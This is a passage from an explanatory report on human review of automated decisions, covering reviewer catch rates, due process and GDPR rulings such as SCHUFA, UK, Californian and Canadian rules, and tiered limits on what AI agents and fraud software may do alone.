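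The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. IMDA recommends monitoring it along with response times. If the bank knows roughly how often its software is wrong, it can use the override rate to work out the largest share of mistakes that reviewers could be catching. If they reject 3% of the 1,000 freezes, they have caught at most 30 of the 690 mistakes, or about 4%.

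A higher override rate proves less, because a careful reviewer and a random one can have the same rate. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistaken freezes and never releases a thief rejects 552 freezes. A reviewer who rejects 552 at random would release about 381 honest customers and 171 thieves. To tell them apart, the bank has to find out what happened in a sample of the freezes they rejected and a sample of those they approved.

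Similarly, a reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on a case can't have read the file, but one who spent ten minutes may not have used that time to read it. Average review times can also hide unequal treatment. If a recruiter spends ten minutes on each of 200 green candidates and three seconds on each of 800 red ones, the average is about two minutes per candidate. The employer should therefore report the times for acceptances and rejections separately.

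The bank can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It mixes closed cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue and makes sure her decisions on them don't affect real accounts. If she catches 40 of 50 mistaken freezes, her true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 20%. The bank should also plant correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

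*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but it has a version of this problem. Three experts graded 280 research runs without knowing how each had been produced. The study counted a project as a success if a supervising researcher stopped it because of a design flaw. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from being published, but a bank also has to count the cases in which its reviewers let a thief go.

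Several reviewers can all miss the same mistake. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false. People may also have trouble noticing missing information, such as the Belfast mother's return journey, which was absent from HMRC's travel data.

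Litvak's pooled result also shows the value of a second reading. If two bank reviewers each catch 80% of mistakes independently, and the bank freezes an account only when both agree, about 28 wrongful freezes remain, compared with 138 after one review. But if half of those 138 look sound to anyone who reads the file, a second reviewer who catches 80% of the rest leaves about 83. The gain also shrinks if the second reviewer can see the first's decision, so the bank should hide both that decision and the software's recommendation.

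Having a second reviewer read a random sample of cases can also show where reviewers disagree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the bank's rules are unclear. Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, because they may have had the same training and read the same misleading file.

### Approving beforehand or sampling afterwards

An institution with too few reviewers to read every case properly can have them glance at every case before the software acts, or read some cases carefully afterwards. Suppose a bank's software places 1,000 one-day holds on payments each day, and the bank has three reviewers. If they approve every hold in advance, they have about 75 seconds for each and will soon be approving holds without reading them. If they instead read a random 100 the same day, they have more than 12 minutes for each. If a faulty update raised the share of wrongful holds from 40% to 70%,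 they would find about 70 in the sample instead of the usual 40, and could stop the software that afternoon.

Sampling directly helps only the people in the sample. The other 900 depend on the hold expiring, on their own complaint, or on the bank finding a fault that it can correct for everyone. Sampling therefore works for holds, which end automatically after a day, but works badly for freezes that take 30 days to lift. For those freezes, the bank should require approval and limit recommendations to the 105 a day that the same three reviewers can read properly.

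The need for review also depends on how often the software is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where checking every figure in a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking everything saves time only when the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). By similar reasoning, freezes that are wrong 69% of the time need individual review, but reviewing a sample is enough for a system that is wrong once in 1,000 harmless, reversible actions.

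The sample should include cases that the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-aid payments in US jurisdictions. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged and corrected 60% of the real errors in them, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment accuracy. When staff corrected all of those errors, 21 met it. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 24, even when staff corrected only 60% of the errors in flagged cases.

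Reviewers who sample an AI agent's work need to see the steps it took as well as the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that they have to supervise an agent while it works. Anthropic's figures suggest that constant requests would soon exhaust the supervisor. An agent that investigates accounts could instead read records without interruption, then stop once, before it freezes anything, and show the reviewer what it found and what it failed to check.

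## What the law requires before and after an automatic decision

The law may not let a bank review only a sample of its holds, even if the bank's tests show that this protects customers better than having tired reviewers approve every one. Some institutions must hear from the person before they act, others must let a human make the decision, and most have duties to the person afterwards. Which duties apply depends on who is acting, what is at stake and how much of the decision the software has already made.

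### When a hearing must come first

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as property. This rule does not bind private banks, but a bank that freezes an account must obey consumer statutes, its contract with the customer, and any regulator's or court's order against it, such as the one against Bank of America.

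*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare payments in New York City. The city gave recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could get a full hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments, because a person who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits. The city had to give its reasons in time for her to answer them, and let her speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. An official who had not taken part in the original decision then had to decide the case based on the evidence and explain the result.

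Six years later, the Court refused to extend this to disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), an agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and stopped his payments. The Court held, by six votes to two, that he could wait for his hearing. It weighed three factors:

1. the importance of what the person stands to lose,
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it,
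3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed that many recipients had something else to live on. It also thought that doctors' written reports left less room for error than the disputes over conduct and credibility common in welfare cases. Back payments would not have undone the harm to Eldridge in the meantime, which Justice William Brennan described in his dissent. A lender had foreclosed on his home, a creditor had repossessed the furniture, and the family was sleeping in one bed.

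The justices had trouble measuring the second factor. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a later stage, depending on the method. The Court relied on neither figure, partly because claimants could add new evidence during the process, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the file.

Suppose an American state had suspended child benefits based on travel data, as HMRC did in Britain. The payment was modest and not reserved for poor families, so the case falls somewhere between welfare and disability benefits on the first factor. The second factor weighs heavily against the agency, because HMRC had to reverse about six in ten of its suspensions, and an early payroll check would have prevented more than a third of those. On the third factor, giving people a month to reply would have cost little compared with the savings.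 A court would probably require notice and a chance to reply before the suspension, though perhaps only in writing.

The test can be expressed in the same terms as the cost of a freeze. If a safeguard lowers the chance of a wrongful suspension by d, and the suspension would do harm H, the safeguard is worth having when d × H exceeds its cost per case. The payroll check cleared 22% of HMRC's matches, so if a wrongful suspension does £100 of harm, running that check first is worth about £22 a case. Courts do not apply the test this literally, and the Court said in *Mathews* that financial cost alone cannot determine whether a safeguard is required.

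In an emergency, governments may act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry it considered spoiled from a cold store, since the owner could sue afterwards if the food had been sound. An agency that stops a payment to a suspected identity thief can make a similar argument for the first day or two. The argument gets weaker each week after that, because the agency has had time to ask the person for evidence.

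Institutions that break these rules may have to pay damages. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people the state had wrongly accused of fraud using its MiDAS system could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018, restricts decisions that no person has made. According to *Explaining automated decision-making*, by the trade journalist Rijo (2026), Article 22 of the regulation applies only if there is a decision, it rests "solely" on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

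An institution may still make such a decision automatically if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face stricter limits. European regulators read the article as a ban with exceptions, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. They also hold that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

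Freezing an account for weeks would almost certainly be significant enough. A one-day hold on a payment is harder to classify, since it does most people very little harm but could make the customer in the first example lose her flat. Fraud controls may also come under an exception. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a country may authorise automatic decisions, but the bank still needs a law that authorises them, or has to show that the automatic freeze is necessary for its contract with the customer.

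The first condition causes the most trouble, because one company often produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sold a lender a woman's score, and the lender then refused her loan application. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, refused to reveal how it weighted her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

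The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against SCHUFA on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The EU court was also concerned that counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

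Suppose 1,000 loan applicants fall below a lender's preferred score. If the lender's staff refuse 980 of them, the bureau has probably made an automated decision about each one, even though an employee signed every refusal. If the staff read the files and refuse only 500, the score looks more like advice. The court gave no percentage, so neither company can be sure how many refusals would make the score a decision. The bureau may not know how its customers use the score, so it has good reason to ask them.

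The same argument could have been made against TransUnion's terrorist alerts in Europe. TransUnion told Ramirez that businesses were supposed to check whether he was the man on the list, but if dealers usually refused anyone with an alert, the alert was in effect the decision. Although the SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, a bank that follows its own fraud score in nearly every case would also find it hard to argue that the score was only a recommendation.

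Uber's case was simpler because its software acted directly. The company automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority examined the period from 2018 to 2022. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about the profiling, as the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

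If the fine stands, it changes Uber's incentives, because a wrongful suspension used to cost the company little more than the staff time spent handling the complaint. The authority only had to show that no person had properly reviewed decisions that took away drivers' work, not that the software was often wrong.

### When a person is part of the decision

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old article still governs HMRC's suspensions of autumn 2025.

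Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The 1.2-second refusals at Cigna would almost certainly count as solely automated under this definition. The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if a person merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

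Article 22B contains what is left of the ban. An institution may not make a significant decision automatically using sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a narrow test that combines contract or law with substantial public interest. It also may not make any significant decision automatically if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data that spares the institution from weighing its interests against the person's. Preventing crime is one of those interests, so a bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically can't rely on this ground. It must use another, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which does require the weighing.

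For all other significant decisions, Article 22C permits automation with four safeguards. The institution must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to add safeguards and to declare whether a particular kind of human role counts as meaningful.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's draft guidance, distinguishes *human involvement* from *human intervention*. Involvement takes place while the decision is being made. If it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and the four safeguards do not apply. Intervention comes after an automatic decision, when the affected person asks someone to look at it again.

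An analyst is involved in a decision if she examines the evidence and agrees to the freeze. She intervenes if the software freezes the account and she reopens the case when the customer calls. If she only reads a random sample of the day's freezes, customers outside the sample get neither involvement nor intervention. The draft says that spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review. A bank that samples its holds, as the last section recommended, therefore still needs a separate way for customers to contest a significant hold.

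The reviewer must have authority to change the outcome and should see both the data the software used and anything new the customer sends. Under the draft, institutions should also track how often reviewers reverse decisions, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty.

The ICO published this draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026 and said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the older guidance once the new version was final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the new regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It is also preparing a statutory code of practice and asked for evidence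 on AI agents by 20 November to help write it (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). The Act is binding in the meantime, but an institution that designs its reviews around the draft may have to change them.

### What the institution owes afterwards

Once an automatic decision has taken effect, the person's rights depend heavily on where she lives and what she has lost.

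| Rules | What the person learns | Human review | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | How the decision was reached, if she asks | Yes, where the institution relies on contract or consent | May 2018 |
| UK, Article 22C | That software made the decision, and why | Yes, if she asks | February 2026 |
| US credit notices | The main reasons for a refusal, and any credit score used | No | 1970s |
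| California | That software will be used, and afterwards how it was used if she asks | Usually, through an opt-out or an appeal | January 2027 |

The EU's right to an explanation was vague until 27 February 2025, when the Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found she could not afford it. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency gave her very little and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

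The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people cannot understand a complicated formula. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how a change in her data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of eight months. If she has lived there for six years, she can then see that the record is wrong and send proof of the correct length.

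An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must now show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The British draft expects something similar even if the applicant doesn't ask. A person refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found. A general privacy notice is not enough. When it announces the decision, the institution should also explain how to object.

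British institutions must act on an objection without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the case is complex. This is far too slow for a frozen account. In the earlier example, the threshold for freezing was 62% when the bank took 30 days to release an account. If the bank took the full three months, with the same daily harm and lasting damage, the threshold would rise to about 78%. The takeover detector's precision is only 31%, so a bank that let it freeze accounts automatically could meet every legal deadline and still do more harm than good.

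Under US federal law, a lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons or say that she can ask for them. A low score on the lender's own system does not count as a reason. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

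These notices, called adverse action notices, reach people who would never think to ask whether software had assessed them, but they don't give those people a right to have a person reconsider the decision. A bank generally doesn't have to send one when it freezes a current account because of its own fraud score, since it has neither refused credit nor used anyone else's report.

US law also divides responsibility differently from the SCHUFA ruling. In the American notice, the lender has to tell the applicant that the credit agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. In Europe, the agency's score may itself count as a decision that the agency has to explain, which makes it easier to correct a score that several lenders use. An American applicant can dispute the data behind the score with the agency, but has to ask each lender why it refused her.

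California's rules on automated decision-making technology go further than the federal notices, but only for the companies they cover. The state's privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a person in decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

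A business must tell people before it uses such software on them, and must usually let them opt out. It can drop the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For a company whose software decides within seconds, an appeal is likely to be cheaper than an opt-out, because only people who get an unfavorable decision will use it. After a decision, people can also ask how the software reached it.

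These rules will affect banks less than the list of decisions suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes much of the information banks hold about their customers. The California law also applies to businesses and not to public agencies, so a Californian whose state benefits stop has to rely on due process instead.

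### Changes still to come in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list when automatic decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company claim that an automatic decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. An online lender could then automate every refusal without having to show that human review was impractical.

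EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition that has limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to drop the change. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects that to happen in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a law, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling remain in force.

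A separate part of the package has already delayed the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. Governments gave their final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the changes took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

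Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act also requires that these people be able to guard against automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of mistakes they must catch. A bank's reviewer could be well trained and still miss four in five wrongful refusals.

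The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses whether someone can repay a loan, but expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud. The takeover detector would therefore not be subject to these duties under that heading, even though a freeze can do more immediate harm than a refused loan. Article 22 still applies to it.

Once the high-risk rules apply, people will also be able to ask for an explanation of a significant adverse decision based on one of these systems, including the AI's role in it. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so an employer could not avoid it by having a manager approve each rejection, as it might under Article 22.

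### Whether Britain's looser rules protect people

Supporters of the British approach say that the old ban stopped useful automation without improving decisions. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the government calls the new rules a "more permissive framework", and the law firm Travers Smith describes them as more flexible in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. An institution no longer has to fit each automatic decision into an exception before it can help people quickly. It still has many duties, and Wiggin takes the length of the draft guidance as a sign of this.

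The better argument for the change, based on the evidence on reviewers, is that a ban on solely automated decisions encourages institutions to add a person who approves everything, which costs money and catches few mistakes. Under the British rules, the bank can admit that software made the decision and use the same staff to help customers who object. Those customers may add facts missing from the file.

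Critics answer that this shifts the work of catching mistakes to the people harmed by them. The regulator itself says the change replaces a prohibition with a right of challenge, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. That right doesn't help people who never open the letter telling them about the decision, and those who do can use it only after the harm has begun, such as when their rent is already late.

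In the freeze example, a reviewer who sees every case first and catches 20% of the mistakes leaves 552 of the 690 honest customers frozen. If the software acts alone, 20% of the wrongly frozen customers object, and reviewers get all those cases right, the same number stay frozen, but the other 138 also go without their money until someone answers their objections. Allowing challenges afterwards leaves fewer people wrongly frozen only if the share who object and win is larger than the share of mistakes that reviewers would have caught beforehand.

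That difference hardly matters for a one-day hold, which ends whether or not the customer objects, and there the British rule seems more sensible. It matters a great deal when a benefit suspension lasts until the recipient proves her case. The people least able to object are often those with the least money to fall back on. British law treats both cases alike if their effects are significant, whereas Canada's federal rules grade automated decisions by how much harm they could do. The ICO's draft mentions whether people can reverse the effects in time, but only as one of several factors in deciding how an institution should hear objections.

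Employers also still have a reason to use a token reviewer under the British rules. If an employer can persuade a regulator that a manager's glance at each red-rated candidate was meaningful, those candidates lose all four safeguards, including the right to have someone read their answers. An employer that wrongly believes its software only supports human decisions, as many in the ICO's study probably did, will see no reason to offer rejected candidates a human review.

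## Setting and changing the limit on autonomy

The law often leaves an institution to decide how much its software may do alone. To set that limit, the institution has to combine what it knows about identity, the facts and recourse. It can add up a score, sort actions into tiers, or base the limit on the weakest of the three conditions.

### Adding up a score

Canada's federal departments score systems that make or support decisions about people. They complete a mandatory questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they begin designing a system and again before they put it into use. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine which of four levels the system is in. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*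 sets out what each level means.

| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | Only a person |

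Suppose a benefits system scores 90 of 169 risk points. That is 53%, or Level III, so a person must make every final decision. The department can deduct 15% from this score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of 77, but gets no deduction if it earns fewer. With the deduction, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, and the software may decide alone. The deduction moves any system that scores between 87 and 100 points from Level III to Level II.

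The deduction gives departments a reason to build audit trails and a recourse process, which count towards mitigation. But it depends only on the total mitigation score, so a department can lose 15 points anywhere in the mitigation questions and still receive it.

The total score can also hide a high risk in one area. Questions about impact, such as how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, add at most 52 points. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system that dangerous would score points elsewhere, but it would need another 27 to reach Level III. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, which can lower the score.

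An institution that adds up test results can also miss an agent's failure on one kind of task. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate under which an agent is approved if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, sent to a person for review if it passes 80% to 95%, and blocked below that. If 50 of 1,000 scenarios concern identity, an agent could fail all 50 and still be approved if it passes the rest.

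Canada amended its directive on 24 June 2025. The 2023 version required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, kept that rule and added that people must review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them. The government's *Progress on AI in government* summarizes the final amendments as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, and mentions no change to who makes the final decision.

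The directive also covers software that only advises. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to systems that estimate the probability that a transaction is fraudulent or recommend that an officer refuse a benefit. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as a decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by calling the result an escalation. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt.

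### Sorting actions into tiers

Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorts types of action instead of scoring whole systems. Before switching on an AI agent it had built to handle its own staff's IT requests, the company assessed each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The assessment produced three tiers, which IMDA describes.

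| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts alone, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts in the bookkeeping system, failed connections between programs | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases, changes to permissions | Nothing |

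Staff can understand and apply this scheme easily, and engineers no longer spend time on most requests. Dayos says it saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by retiring its old ticketing system. The case study doesn't report how often the agent made mistakes, including in Tier 1.

Dayos puts password resets in Tier 1 because it considers them fully reversible. An engineer can change the password again in a minute. But if the requester is an impostor, the reset may let him read an employee's email, and nobody can undo that, as Meta found with its recovery tool. As a safeguard, the agent proposes a solution and asks the requester to confirm it, but an impostor would do so. An audit might find the reset later, but only if it is in the sample.

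The tier therefore depends on who is asking as well as what they ask for. A company could leave a reset in Tier 1 when the request comes from the employee's own registered laptop, and move it to Tier 2 when it comes from an unknown phone or concerns an administrator's account. Access requests need a similar split, because Dayos lets the agent handle them alone but does not let it change permissions, and granting access often means changing a permission.

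OCBC's private bank uses AI agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, but does not let them make decisions. Staff check the work after the agents have processed the income documents, so they can catch a misread tax filing before it affects the conclusion, and they also approve the final memo. An advisory-only rule like this suits work where one memo can affect a large account and nothing has to happen within seconds, but it would be too slow for a bank that has to stop instant payments.

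### Letting the weakest condition decide

Under the third approach, the institution grades three conditions (identity, verification and recourse) separately for each type of action, and the lowest grade sets the limit. If any condition is weak, the software may only recommend. If the lowest grade is moderate, the software may take a short, expiring action such as a one-day hold. If all three are strong, it may take the full action within set caps. An unmeasured condition counts as weak, which is the opposite of Canada's instruction for unknown answers.

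The lowest grade is a better guide than the average because an action is right only if the institution has both the right person and the right facts. Let i be the chance that it has the right person, and v the chance that the facts are right when it does. The chance that the action is right is i × v, which can't be higher than either i or v. If i is 70% and v is 99%, their average is about 85%, but the action is right only about 69% of the time. Perfect verification would raise that to only 70%.

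Recourse has a different effect because it comes after the mistake. If r is the share of wrongful actions that the institution repairs before they do lasting harm, the share of all actions that do lasting harm to the wrong person is:

(1 − i × v) × (1 − r)

The takeover detector in the earlier example is correct for 31% of the accounts it flags. If the bank repairs 95% of its wrongful freezes in time, only about 3% of all freezes do lasting harm to an honest customer. Good recourse can therefore make up for much of the weakness in verification, as long as the harm is brief and the bank can repair it.

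Faster work by staff can't make up for weak identity checks, because the bank has to recognise the real customer before it can give her account back. If it can recognise only 70% of honest customers, r can't exceed 70%, and at least 21% of all freezes do lasting harm.

Making it faster to lift a block may also help the thief. Suppose that 310 of 1,000 flagged accounts have really been taken over, and that in 40% of those takeovers the thief has already changed the phone number. The bank's notice then goes to the thief in 124 cases. Now suppose the bank replaces a branch visit, which takes a day to arrange, with a link in the notice that lifts the block at once. This saves the 690 honest customers £60 each, or about £41,000 in total, but lets the 124 thieves take £2,000 each, or £248,000. The bank could prevent much of this by sending notices only to contact details that were on the account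 before the suspicious activity began.

A mistaken match with someone else's record is a partial exception. If a bank confuses a customer with a man on a sanctions list, its notice still goes to the customer, who can reply that she is not that man. Fast recourse helps her, but only if the bank can confirm who she is when she calls.

The rule therefore needs to let fast recourse raise a weak verification grade to moderate if identity is strong, the harm stays small for as long as the action lasts, and the institution can fully repair it. Recourse can't raise the grade to strong, so the software gains only the power to take a short action that expires.

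### A freeze, a refusal and a police report

The grades below are invented. A weak grade is worth one point, a moderate grade two and a strong grade three. If an institution automated every action with a total of at least six, it would automate all three.

| Recommendation | Identity | Verification | Recourse | Total | Limit under the weakest-condition rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze an account | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | One-day block |
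| Refuse a loan | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Recommend only |
| Report a claimant to the police | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Recommend only |

In the account freeze example, the detector has flagged a customer's account after a login from a new phone. The bank knows whose account it is, and the owner can prove her identity with a passport scan, which a thief with her password would not have. Verification is weak because most flags are wrong and nobody has called her. But customers who prove their identity regain access within a day, and this recourse raises the verification rating to moderate. The software may therefore block payments for one day, and then a person must decide whether to continue the block.

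The loan applicant has also proved her identity, and her credit file matches her name, birth date and address. The file shows an unpaid debt, which the lender has not confirmed with the company that reported it. If the entry is wrong, correcting it takes a month, and other lenders who use the same file will refuse her in the meantime. A person should therefore decide whether to refuse her. The software can still ask her for a bank statement or proof of payment without anyone's approval, because the request takes nothing away from her.

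The insurance claimant sent photographs of a damaged car that are identical to photographs in an older claim. The match is strong evidence that somebody reused them, but weaker evidence about who did, because a fraudster may have bought the policy in another person's name. A police report would then accuse the victim. The insurer also can't undo a report once the police have it. The software may put the claim in an internal queue with a flag that expires, but an investigator should decide whether to involve the police.

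The total score gets these cases wrong because it lets excellent photographs or a reliable login offset a mistake that nobody can repair. Tiers could get them right, but only if the institution assigned each tier based on the condition of the case, not just the name of the action.

### Whether the rule is too cautious

One weak condition can block an action that would do far more good than harm. In the freeze example, strictly applying the lowest grade would send all 288 flagged accounts to a reviewer while thieves kept spending. That would cost £338 per account, compared with £41 for a one-day freeze, or about £85,000 more in total. The adjustment for fast recourse avoids most of this loss. A one-day block with a review costs £66 per account, or about £7,000 more in total than the freeze.

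The rule is also crude. It gives the same weak grade to a lender that takes a month to correct a file and one that takes a year. An institution with reliable figures for precision, release times and harm should use them to decide which actions are worthwhile, because they are more informative than three grades. The rule is most useful when some of those figures are guesses. An optimistic guess about precision can make almost any freeze look worthwhile on average, but it doesn't change whether a customer can get her account back.

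Sending a case to a person helps only if she can get information the software didn't have. The institution should therefore show her which condition was weak and give her time to strengthen it, for instance by calling the company that reported the loan applicant's debt.

The complaint is strongest in an emergency. If a platform's software detects what looks like a plan for an attack that night, people could die while the platform waits for a reviewer. But the platform can keep a reviewer on duty all night, and reading one conversation takes minutes. An institution that can't keep a reviewer on duty has a harder choice between waiting and letting the software act alone, and it should decide in advance and publish its decision.

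### From a recommendation to an automatic action

An institution can turn the rule into a sequence of checks that ordinary code carries out before each action:

1. Confirm that the action is on a short list of permitted actions. Withhold the software's access to everything else.
2. Check identity: that the evidence concerns this person, that the notice will reach them, and that the instruction comes from the institution's own system.
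3. Confirm the main fact with a second source that does not get its data from the first. If there isn't one, allow only a short action that the institution can fully repair.
4. Check the caps on the amount and on the number of actions per hour and per day. Set the daily cap no higher than the staff could handle if every wrongly affected person appealed.
5. Set an end time when the action begins. The action stops then unless a person renews it and records why.
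6. Tell the person what has happened, which fact the decision relied on, when the action will end and how to contest it.
7. If any check fails, take no action and refer the case to a person, naming the check that failed.

A company could apply these steps to password resets. Its agent may reset passwords for ordinary accounts but has no access to administrators' accounts. The request must come from a laptop registered to the employee, and the staff directory must show that she still works there. The agent may do no more than 20 resets an hour, and each temporary password lasts 30 minutes. The company also sends a message to the phone number it has on file for the employee. A request from an unknown device fails the identity check, so IT staff call the employee on that number.

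These limits won't stop a colleague who borrows her unlocked laptop. But an impostor would have to fool the company about both the device and the phone to use the account for long without her noticing.

The order matters for steps that cost money or reveal information. A bank should check the caps before it pays for an outside database search, and it should confirm whose phone number it has before sending a message about suspected fraud. It also needs to store the result of each step. If it later discovers that one database was wrong for a week, it can find every action that relied on that data without reopening the rest.

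### Widening the limit in stages

Most institutions start with too little evidence to give anything a strong grade. They can collect more in stages, starting with a shadow mode in which the software makes recommendations on real cases that don't take effect. Staff compare these recommendations with their own decisions.

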